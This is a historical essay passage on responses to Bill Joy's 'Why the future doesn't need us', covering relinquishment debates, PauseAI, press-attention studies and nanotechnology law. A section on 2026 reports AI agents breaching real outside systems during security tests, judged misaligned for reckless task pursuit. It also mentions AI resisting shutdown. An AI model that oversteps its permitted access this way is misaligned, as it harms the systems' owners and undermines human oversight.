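*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) makes the opposite criticism, that Joy's remedy was too weak. John Seely Brown had run Xerox's research center in Silicon Valley, and Paul Duguid was a historian who often wrote with him. As they read him, Joy was relying on individual scientists of good conscience to refuse dangerous work, which seemed a very small defense against human extinction.

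Brown and Duguid traced the weakness in Joy's argument to what they called tunnel vision, predicting the future by projecting a technology forward while ignoring everything around it. Their example was R. M. Langer, a physicist who in 1940 predicted household uranium power and cars that ran on a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. He had not accounted for cost, protest, regulation or the coal industry. Joy wrote that the world was rushing ahead with "no brakes", and they replied that he couldn't see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology.

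Brown and Duguid's best evidence was biotechnology. In the late 1990s, genetically modified crops looked unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Then European regulators, Indian protesters and consumers in several countries hindered their spread. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination it caused. Brown and Duguid also pointed to the early twentieth century, when Americans responded to industrial upheaval by founding bodies such as the NAACP and the ACLU. They wanted the same inventiveness again, and "radically new institutions". They worried that Joy's gloom would discourage people from trying.

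This was good advice, though Brown and Duguid did not design an institution either. They also thought robots posed little threat, citing a 2000 conference of robotics experts that rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing people at zero on a scale of zero to five. Readers they persuaded would have had even less reason than Joy's readers to start an organization concerned with AI.

Joy had proposed both worldwide inspection and an oath for individual scientists, so his critics described his remedy in ways that seem contradictory. Postrel feared a worldwide surveillance state, while Brown and Duguid saw a few scientists quietly declining to take part. Joy had much less to offer at the levels in between, where most organizations work.

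### The people who already cared

Joy's remedy may have lost him the most support among people who already took his subject seriously. On March 13, 2000, the day the magazine went on sale, one subscriber to the Extropy Institute's email list explained why many members would disagree with the essay, which most of them had not yet read. The subscriber wrote that they did not want gray goo or an engineered plague to wipe everybody out, but accepted that humanity might become entirely nonbiological. Some, like Moravec, would not mind if no present-day humans survived, provided that machines we had built succeeded us. The subscriber thought that resisting such successors sounded like "mindless genetic programming talking".

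Two days later Jim Fehlinger, who had read only the newspaper reports, objected to Joy's manner and complained of "sanctimonious self-aggrandizement" in the comparison with Einstein. In April T0Morrow objected to Joy's remark that people had designed the economic system, and thought Joy misunderstood how order arises without a designer (*Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, 2000). In June a member passed on the judgment that bans on research would require "a global police state even to fail plausibly" (*Article critiquing Bill Joy*, 2000).

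By then the Extropy Institute had organized a reply. On May 18, More (2000) announced to the press in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* that Kurzweil, the artist Natasha Vita-More and a growing list of others had joined him in rebutting the essay. Joy's call to stop had therefore led at least one small group to campaign against it.

Some of these people would not have joined Joy whatever remedy he proposed, because they were content for machines to replace humanity. Yudkowsky is a better example of a recruit whom Joy's remedy lost, because he agreed with Joy about the danger. On February 17, 2001, after another subscriber mocked Joy's line about the "perfection of extreme evil", Yudkowsky replied, "He's perfectly right." He wrote that the threats were "more or less real" and only the remedies were "unworkable". He said that if aliens landed, Joy would scream and run around in circles,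 while the Men in Black, whom Yudkowsky tried to emulate, would ask the aliens for their passports.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that if humanity could decide together not to develop AI, it could much more easily end world hunger. He suggested that advocates of relinquishment first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. Meanwhile, computers would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement".

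Yudkowsky also thought that a delay would make things worse. More computing power makes an AI easier to build, because brute force can replace some of the understanding, but he saw no reason why it should make the AI's goals easier to get right. The longer the world waited, the less AI builders would need to understand, and the more likely one of them would succeed without knowing how to make an AI friendly. A ban would also put people who cared less about safety in the lead.

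In his example, trying to stop AI has a 5 percent chance of success, and failure brings a 90 percent risk of destruction, so the overall risk is 95 percent of 90 percent, or 85.5 percent. Building AI carefully carries a 20 percent risk. Someone who finds every risk of extinction equally unbearable may still prefer trying to stop AI, because only that offers a chance of no risk at all. That spring Yudkowsky accused Joy of this mistake. He also told another subscriber that anyone who wanted to slow down should explain why it would help in as much detail as he had explained why it would hurt.

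The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 20 percent figure, and nobody in 2001 knew how dangerous a carefully built AI would be. Also, not everyone interested in AI risk shared the institute's distrust of government. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called its neglect of the political process "a fundamental error".

### Joy's defense

Joy answered the claim that nobody gives up a powerful technology by pointing out that the United States had given up biological weapons. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he described the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons as further steps in the same direction. He hoped that nuclear weapons would come next. He thought that getting rid of all but 100 of them would end the threat of extinction and help to build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous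 technologies".

Joy's critics mostly ignored the idea of relinquishment as a habit, though it is a decent answer to the complaint that relinquishment is all or nothing. People can acquire the habit one treaty at a time, and a small group can campaign for the next treaty.

The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. Postrel pointed out that the United States gave up the weapons but kept the Centers for Disease Control and went on inoculating its troops. It had renounced one use of biology and continued the research needed for defense, whereas Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for most of the next two decades.

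The essay also called for more practical work than the critics noticed. Joy wanted an oath for scientists, which someone would have to write. He wanted inspections that would not expose companies' secrets, and he wrote that checking compliance gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one. A dozen engineers and lawyers with a small grant could have spent 2001 working out which forbidden GNR activities an inspector could tell from permitted ones. The scientists of the Pugwash Conferences, whom Joy admired, had done this kind of work on nuclear weapons for decades without any power to make governments agree. Relinquishment did not rule out an organization, but Joy did not set one up or divide his remedy into tasks that others could take on.

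By the end of 2003 Joy was describing his aim differently. He told Reiss that the technologies would not stop on their own, so the task was to give "the good guys a head start". That is close to what More had recommended in 2000. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute quoted the line in *Bill Joy today* and said it sounded right to her. For her, at least, the old quarrel had apparently been about the remedy, but her approval led to nothing more than a short notice on a website. Joy had just left Sun and was not offering anyone a project to work on.

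Joy told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that his venture capital firm had raised $200 million for defenses against biological attack and pandemics. He said the world needed several antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid diagnosis and vaccines that factories could produce quickly. A company could work on any of these. Joy still wanted limits on what scientists published about dangerous germs. He also suggested making companies insure against catastrophes, so that the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell.

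The fund is some of the best evidence that the remedy mattered. Joy had warned about both germs and intelligent machines, with the same reputation behind both warnings. Money and work followed once he had a remedy for germs that was something people could build, but he never had one like that for the machines. The comparison isn't perfect, because bird flu was in the news in 2006 and venture capital firms exist to fund companies, not treaties.

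### The return of relinquishment

If a demand to stop cannot sustain an organization, groups that want to halt AI should not last. Several have now lasted for years.

The most surprising convert is the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected research on safe AI to succeed in time. The next year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. That call is consistent with Yudkowsky's arithmetic of 2001. With the other numbers unchanged, trying to stop becomes the better bet once the risk of building AI carefully exceeds 85.5 percent, and the book's title implies a higher risk than that.

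But MIRI is a poor test, because it had survived for more than twenty years on other work before it asked for a halt, and in 2024 it was funded largely by savings from its cryptocurrency donors.

PauseAI is a better example because its only purpose has always been to pause AI development. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in the spring of 2023, and a handful of people attended its first protest, at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its volunteers, now in many countries, write to legislators, hand out leaflets and demonstrate outside AI companies. They have not obtained a pause, and no small group could obtain one alone, but they have plenty to do. Opponents of nuclear weapons have worked in much the same way since the 1950s. The claim that people who want something stopped will have no work is therefore false as a general rule.

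PauseAI can protest outside companies that say openly that they are trying to build machines smarter than people. Joy's readers in 2000 had no such companies to protest against. One of the few organizations with that declared aim was the Singularity Institute, which had no product and hardly any staff. Opponents of genetically modified crops wanted a technology stopped as much as Joy did, and that demand did not prevent them from organizing. They had Monsanto to boycott and fields to uproot, and as Brown and Duguid described, they were doing real damage to the industry in the year Joy's essay appeared.

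The industry is also concentrated now. A few companies train the most capable models, so a campaigner or a government knows whom to address. These companies need huge numbers of specialized chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the best ones. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the top chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky had objected to regulation because he doubted that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would also guarantee a friendly machine, any more than a law could make programmers write good code. A limit on chips avoids this objection, because an inspector can count them without judging whether a machine is friendly. By Joy's own rule about verification, a halt would be much easier to check today than in 2000, because few permitted activities look like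 the training of a very large model.

But eight chips would fit in one of Postrel's garages. Yudkowsky's old point about cheaper computing still applies too, since better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips. The permitted number would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to search smaller and smaller places. Counting chips could sustain a halt for some years, perhaps many, but not permanently. McGinnis's worry about hostile countries also remains, because at least the United States and China would have to accept a halt, and neither has.

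## The case that progress in AI set the timing

Joy's readers had no AI companies to protest against. Some people think the state of the technology explains most of what followed. In their view, Joy's warning led nowhere because no machine of the time looked dangerous. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. They think people started to worry when they met systems that could do many things, and would have worried at about the same time without Yudkowsky's writing or Hawking's comments to the BBC.

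Pethokoukis takes roughly this position in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*. He writes that AI has only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about its effects. To him, Joy's essay mainly shows how sure people were in 2000 that the technology boom would continue.

If progress set the timing, attention to AI risk should rise after advances in AI, whatever campaigners and famous people were doing. Researchers have measured attention in several ways, so at least some of the dates can be checked.

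### Downs's cycle and the year 2000

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs set out a five-stage theory of how Americans take up public problems and then drop them. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints much of his article. In the first stage, a problem worries some experts or interest groups but not the public. In the second, a dramatic event or something else alarms the public, which is also confident that society can soon fix the problem. In the third, people learn that fixing it would be expensive and that many of them benefit from its cause. In the fourth, interest declines because some people get discouraged, some would rather not think about the problem and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually attracting attention. In the last stage, the old problem returns to the news only now and then.

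The reaction to Joy's essay only partly followed this course. The week of March 13, 2000 looks like Downs's moment of alarm, but hardly anyone was confident of a quick solution. Downs also expected people to learn gradually what a solution would require of them, whereas Joy told his readers in the essay itself, by asking them to give up technologies that promised cures and wealth.

A simple explanation for the decline in attention to Joy's essay is that reporters had nothing new to write about. In the autumn of 2000, there was no dangerous robot to justify a second story. Competing news explains less of the decline. Technology shares started falling the week the magazine went on sale, and the economy was in recession by early 2001, yet lecture series and churches went on discussing the essay for about a year. The attacks of September 11 came months after that discussion had faded, so they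 cannot have caused the decline, though they probably made it harder for anyone to revive the subject of intelligent machines.

Downs thought the problems most likely to go through his cycle hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, while benefiting a majority or a powerful few. Intelligent machines were not hurting anybody in 2000. He also thought a problem holds attention only while it is exciting, citing the riots that Americans had watched on television every night.

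He was more optimistic about what remains after the excitement fades. Agencies and programs that governments create at the peak "almost always persist", he wrote, and keep having some effect. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his theory on the US government. It counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern. In the areas where a comparison was possible, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Those areas included defense, which peaked in the Second World War, so the average may not be a good guide to quieter subjects.

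No government created a body to deal with AI risk in 2000 or 2001, so the subject went back to Downs's first stage. A few small groups were alarmed, but the public was thinking about other things.

People can keep caring about an issue after it fades from the headlines. Downs's own example was the environment, and Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of polls on it. Public support for environmental protection was "not a mere flash in the pan", even though pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers about the country's biggest problems. Some of Joy's readers may likewise have stayed quietly worried about robots.

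People who think progress in AI set the timing can use Downs's theory to explain why the alarm of 2000 faded, but not why it came back so much larger. Downs thought that public alarm had little to do with changes in real conditions, which were usually at their worst before the public noticed. With AI, conditions changed a great deal between the two periods of alarm.

### What *Wired* found in 2008 and 2010

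In March 2008, for its fifteenth anniversary, *Wired* looked back at Joy's essay. In "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer", Lucas Graves reported that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were not advanced enough for Joy's scenario to come true. In August 2010 the magazine ran a cover story about a couple of dozen much-promoted inventions that had failed to appear. Reynolds noted that other writers in the issue mentioned designer babies and the Singularity among the unmet expectations.

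Joy had given 2030 as his date for intelligent robots, so neither article refuted him, but they show how the subject looked to well-informed journalists then. The magazine that had published his warning was treating machine intelligence as an outdated prediction, though the Singularity Institute had been at work for ten years and DeepMind was founded that same year.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

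*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) contains the longest record of press attention. Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to May 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots. Three paid workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the listed fears was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

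Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the industry failed to deliver what it had promised. Complaints about lack of progress were most common in 1988, and coverage reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones.

Fast and Horvitz also listed the subjects most closely associated with AI in each period. For 2000 to 2004, the years just after Joy's essay, these included nanotechnology and drones, but also vacuum cleaners, dolls and the Segway scooter. "Doomsday" appears on the list for 2010 to 2015.

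The share of articles about AI that mentioned a fear of losing control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a mention if even one of the three workers saw it. When they checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were wrongly counted. However, they found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, using software trained on the newspaper paragraphs.

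The date of the general rise, late 2009, is more useful. It was more than four years before Hawking's article in the *Independent*, so famous endorsers cannot have started the rise. Fast and Horvitz said the cause was unclear, but noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. According to the *Times*, the researchers were "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" and were debating whether to limit some research. They were professionals reacting to progress in their own field, which is how concern would begin if the progress explanation is right.

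### Before and after ChatGPT

Several other studies of the press put the big increase somewhat later, in 2014–2016, according to the review in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). In one study, about 40 percent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in 2018. Another found that coverage in leading English-language newspapers had declined since 2018.

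Ryazanov and his co-authors then made their own comparison, using 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The researchers used software to label about 49,000 sentences by the kind of situation each described. A sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, was labeled as a warning with the artists as the speakers. After the release, coverage rose tenfold from an already high level, and writers linked AI with danger more often.

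Those six months also included the letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and, in the last days, the statement on extinction, so the study cannot show how much of the talk of danger came from the chatbot and how much from the people warning about it. But the chatbot came first, nearly four months before the pause letter, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing that letter in the summer of 2022.

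In Sweden, the new worries were mostly about short-term risks. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI, 31 of them by academics and 14 by politicians. Three readers divided up the pieces and judged whether each centered on a short-term risk such as misinformation, a long-term risk such as extinction, or no risk. Short-term risks gained most from 2022 onward. The sample is small, and one person's judgment decided most of the labels, but the result suggests that we shouldn't treat all concern about AI as concern about losing control of it.

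### What repeated surveys found

Polls that repeat the same questions over time are the best evidence of a change in public opinion, but few exist for AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on one, a representative survey in which Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier polls and finds that concern appeared to have risen wherever pollsters had repeated their questions.

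*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares AI researchers' answers from 2023 with those of a similar group surveyed fourteen months earlier, before ChatGPT. The 2023 group expected machines to match human performance 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the wording of the question. But surprisingly, a majority in both years gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. For one version of the question in 2023, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 researchers.

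Progress had changed the researchers' minds about when such machines would arrive, but it is much less clear that it had changed their minds about whether the machines would be dangerous. Most of them already took the danger seriously before ChatGPT existed. The comparison is crude, because that majority may have grown since, but it does not fit the idea that professionals began to worry only after ChatGPT impressed them.

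By the autumn of 2026, the American public was uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center conducted from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast, by 76 percent to 54 percent. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

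It is easy to agree that people should stay in control when the question mentions no trade-off, so comparing that answer with others in the same poll is more informative. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of respondents gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Protecting workers rated about as high as human control, so the poll cannot show which worry made people want AI to slow down.

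### Which came first

The dates line up as follows.

| Period | Advance or event in AI | Famous endorsement | Measured attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | Deep Blue wins at chess | Joy, 2000 | Steep rise in *Times* coverage still years away |
| Late 2009 | Neural networks revive | None | *Times* coverage starts to rise steeply |
| 2012–2016 | Neural networks excel at recognizing images (2012) and at the board game Go (2016) | Hawking, Musk and Gates, 2014–15 | Several studies date a large rise to 2014–16 |
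| 2018–2020 | GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT (2020) | No major new one | One study finds coverage falling |
| November 2022–May 2023 | ChatGPT | Pause letter, Hinton and extinction statement, from March 2023 | Coverage rises tenfold |
| June–September 2026 | AI agents enter outside systems | Gates in August, Amodei in September | 64 percent say AI is developing too fast |

In 2009, 2022 and 2026, advances in AI came before the endorsements. The mid-2010s are harder to interpret. Hawking and Musk spoke after the breakthrough in image recognition but before the victory at Go, and press coverage grew in the same years. Progress in AI and the famous speakers probably both contributed to that growth.

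GPT-3 fits poorly with a simple version of the progress explanation. It was a large technical advance that researchers noticed, but newspapers were apparently losing interest in AI at the time. ChatGPT was a smaller technical step, but anyone could try it for free. The public seems to respond to systems it can see and use, which may be years behind what laboratories know how to build.

### The intrusions of 2026

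Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the public agenda. The nearest thing in the spring of 2000 was the ILOVEYOU worm, which copied itself by email to millions of computers. A young man in Manila released it a few weeks after Joy's essay appeared, and it matched Joy's fear of what one person could do with self-copying technology. But the worm had no intelligence, and people learned from it to be careful with attachments. The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters then drew attention to terrorism and biological weapons.

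In 2026, AI risk had incidents of its own. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported in August that Meta had found a case too. In September, *The Indian Express* published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

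The harm was small, but governments reacted. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government had not heard about it until September. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. In 2003 Joy had told an interviewer that it would take a catastrophe to make scientists accept limits. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, and no government has yet imposed a limit because of them.

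The Commission could move quickly because it already had the legal authority. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, and the Commission's powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their makers took effect on August 2, 2026, three days after Anthropic's first disclosure. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers thought a research exemption might cover such tests. Even so, officials who read about the intrusions had a law to consult, whereas no one would have been responsible for responding if a machine had done the same thing in 2000.

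The incidents also changed how reporters wrote. Ortutay and Sanders described the danger of AI evading human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. They mentioned that the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and that President Trump objected because China might gain an advantage. The poll they were reporting came only a few weeks after the intrusions and the essays by Gates and Amodei, so it cannot separate the effects of the three.

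### Where the argument came from

Progress in AI explains the dates better than persistence or prominence does, but it explains less well what people were afraid of. Anyone who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 could see that it might write propaganda or take a copywriter's job, and Swedish opinion writers took up risks of that kind. It takes an argument, not just experience with a chatbot, to conclude that a far more capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist being switched off. In 2022 that argument was already available in detail, with replies to the usual objections. The Future of Life Institute could therefore publish a letter within four months of ChatGPT's release, because it did not have to work out what to say.

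The same is true of the intrusions. Anthropic called its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, pursuing their tasks recklessly and discounting evidence that the systems were real. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere, including Stuart Russell, had brought the word "alignment" into use in this sense in about 2014. Without that term, Anthropic might have described the events as a security failure, as the Australian government largely did.

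Defenders of the progress explanation can answer that the argument is not very hard to think of. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published the core of it in 1960, warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Many clever people were working on AI by 2022, and once the machines were good enough, some of those people would surely have had the same thought. This is plausible, but it might have taken them years to develop that thought into a literature.

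The best test would be to study researchers who had no contact with the early groups. A survey could ask AI researchers when they first took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, what prompted them, and whether they had by then read Yudkowsky or Bostrom or met anyone who had. It could also include people who trained in countries where few read the English-language blogs. If researchers without contact are about as likely as the others to fear losing control of AI, and began to after the same advances, the field could have come to this concern without the small groups. If they worry mainly about jobs and misinformation, the groups made a difference that progress alone would not have.

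Hinton's case does not show whether better AI or the argument about its risks changes people's minds, because new models changed his but he had heard Bostrom's argument years earlier. Comparing researchers with people who seek the subject out does not settle the question either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median audience member at a Harvard event arrived with an estimate of 40 to 60 percent for extinction or a permanent loss of power, around ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, and it answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had improved considerably. Its members had therefore probably had more contact with the argument and had certainly seen better AI, and their answers do not show which of the two made them more worried.

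## What became of Joy's warnings about nanotechnology and biotechnology

Joy wanted limits on AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology. He warned about all three in the same essay and proposed the same remedy for each, but the warnings did not fare equally. This suggests that neither his fame nor his remedy decided what happened next.

Nanotechnology and genetics also matter to the claim that the essay left no institutional legacy. Nobody founded an organization because of the essay, but a law, a program or a funded post would also count as a legacy, and there are several candidates in nanotechnology. All of them came after the essay, but that is little evidence of its influence unless somebody involved cited Joy as a reason.

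### An ethics budget older than the essay

The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, a program of research on materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, promised from the start to study nanotechnology's effects on society. This was not a response to Joy, whose essay came later. President Clinton announced the initiative on January 21, 2000, and the detailed plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), went to Congress on February 7, five weeks before the essay went on sale. The plan's budget for ethical, legal and social questions and the training of workers was to rise from $15 million to $28 million, out of a total of $495 million.

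Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, traced the idea to older programs. The Human Genome Project had paid for research on ethics for about a decade. In 1999 the president's advisory committee on information technology, which Joy then co-chaired, had recommended research on the socioeconomic effects of computing. Joy may therefore have had a small part in the precedent, though hardly anyone associates the committee's report with him.

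The essay helped make nanotechnology famous. Bennett and Sarewitz counted 183 mentions of the word in a database of newspapers and magazines in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They thought Joy was perhaps as important to this growth as the new federal program. The counts are not enough to confirm this, because the program and the essay appeared within weeks of each other and universities were also advertising their research to win some of the program's money.

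In September 2000 the National Science Foundation held a two-day workshop on what nanotechnology might do to society. It would probably have held one without Joy's warning, given what the February plan promised, but several speakers had plainly come to answer him. Tenner (2001), in *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, named Joy and Drexler as examples of a new alarm among "the leaders of change". Another contributor subtitled his chapter "Why the Future Needs Us". Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, did not name Joy in his remarks. But he wrote that the main fear of 2000 was a self-copying "nanobot" and called such machines "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to the excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*.

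The American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted Joy's whole essay in its 2001 policy yearbook, according to the Foresight Institute's *AAAS examines impacts of nanotechnology*. The editors printed several responses alongside it, including Brown and Duguid (2000), *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, and a paper from the September workshop. Joy clearly influenced the yearbook, but publishing a yearbook doesn't create jobs or assign anyone a duty.

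Very little money went to research on nanotechnology's societal implications. In 2001 the National Science Foundation invited proposals on the subject, received few and funded none. Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that it spent about $10 million on such research in the program's first four years, while the government spent about $2.7 billion on nanotechnology. That is less than 0.4 percent, compared with the 5 percent that the law required the Human Genome Project to spend on ethics.

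### The law of 2003

The best evidence of Joy's influence on government is a background paper that congressional staff wrote for a hearing on April 9, 2003. It appears in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The staff summarized Joy's essay and wrote that many experts considered his predictions science fiction, but that "his article did energize a debate". They added that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of intelligent nanorobots hunts people, had since brought Joy's concerns to a wider public.

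Joy did not testify before the congressional committee, which heard from a chemist, a political theorist, Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, the group that had kept working in the field. Kurzweil and Peterson both came from the circle that had opposed Joy's remedy.

The bill already required research on ethics before the hearing. The final version, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), became law on December 3 and went further by requiring the government to consider ethical and environmental concerns while nanotechnology was developing, including its possible use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a one-time study of how to develop the technology responsibly, whose topics included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and encryption.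 Whoever wrote the list had presumably come across the Foresight Institute's proposal to encrypt the blueprints of self-copying machines, since encryption would otherwise be an odd topic to include.

Bennett and Sarewitz asked the staff who drafted the law where its provisions came from. The wording about artificial intelligence reflected one representative's worries. A Democrat got citizens' panels included in return for her support, although Republican staff and the Bush administration opposed them. Science bills usually pass without a vote, so any member can hold them up and ask for something. Senate staff wanted a national center on nanotechnology and society because the University of South Carolina seemed likely to win it, and the senior Democrat on their committee came from that state.

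Even so, Bennett and Sarewitz concluded that Congress was responding to the debate that started around the time of Joy's essay, though they added, "Or perhaps not." They had a stake in the matter, since their employer, Arizona State University, won one of two such centers later in 2005. But their account fits the committee's own paper, and together the two sources justify giving Joy part of the credit for a few clauses in a federal law.

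The essay therefore left a small institutional legacy. The law also covered machines more intelligent than people, eleven years before Hawking and Musk gave their warnings, though there is little sign that anyone did much about that clause. Congress later changed the program's outside reviews from every three years to every four, but kept the study of self-replicating machines in the law.

The law's main purpose was to speed up nanotechnology, the opposite of what Joy wanted, and it authorized about $3.7 billion over four years to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* puts federal spending on nanotechnology from 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion.

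Britain's inquiry has a weaker connection to Joy, and there is little evidence that his essay led to it. Prince Charles expressed alarm about nanotechnology in 2003, and the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study it. In July 2004 they reported that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators, and they paid much more attention to whether tiny particles might be toxic. Joy had helped make gray goo famous, but the ETC Group, a Canadian organization that had fought genetically modified crops, had been writing about nanotechnology since 1999. Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004) reported that the group wanted a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles until there were safety standards.

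### The Foresight Institute's fourteen-year start

In the spring of 2000, the Foresight Institute had been working for fourteen years, and the Singularity Institute did not yet exist. Foresight's founder, Drexler, had popularized the word "nanotechnology", and the institute held regular conferences, gave prizes for research and published a newsletter. MIT Technology Review described one conference of about 300 people, more than 120 of them from universities or government laboratories, where the National Science Foundation sponsored a forum. The Singularity Institute had nothing comparable for years after its founding.

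Foresight had also done practical work of a kind that Joy's essay lacked. At a workshop in California in February 1999, its members and guests began to write safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, though no one had yet built a machine to which they would apply. They proposed encryption and a rule that no self-copying machine should be able to reproduce in an uncontrolled natural environment. One way to ensure this was to make the machine depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature, so that an escaped machine would run out of it.

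Foresight's persistence did not bring it much success when the government decided to spend billions on nanotechnology. Drexler asked for a share of the money, and wrote on the website Edge that he wanted the development of molecular machine systems to be "a central priority" of the federal initiative. The officials in charge had other plans, and Drexler's most effective opponent was Smalley.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

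In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers could never work, and he mentioned Joy's fears in the same article. He first calculated how fast assemblers would work if they could be built. One assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need some 19 million years to make twelve grams of carbon, which contain about 600 billion trillion atoms. To be useful, assemblers would have to copy themselves, and that ability also makes them frightening. An assembler made of a billion atoms could build a copy in one second, so after sixty doublings, or one minute, there would be about a billion billion of them. Together they could make the twelve grams in less than a thousandth of a second.

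Smalley then gave two reasons why nobody would ever build an assembler. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that chemical bonds depend on all the atoms nearby, so an assembler would need many tiny arms to control them at once. Arms made of atoms, he argued, are too thick to fit in the space. The second, the problem of sticky fingers, was that atoms would cling to the arm that carried them, so the arm could not always release them in the right place.

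Drexler and seven colleagues, including Peterson, replied later that year. They said that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can be fixed in place while a single arm brings up the other. They accepted that some reactions would be too sticky, but not that all would be. Their best example was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order. They argued that ribosomes could not work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems.

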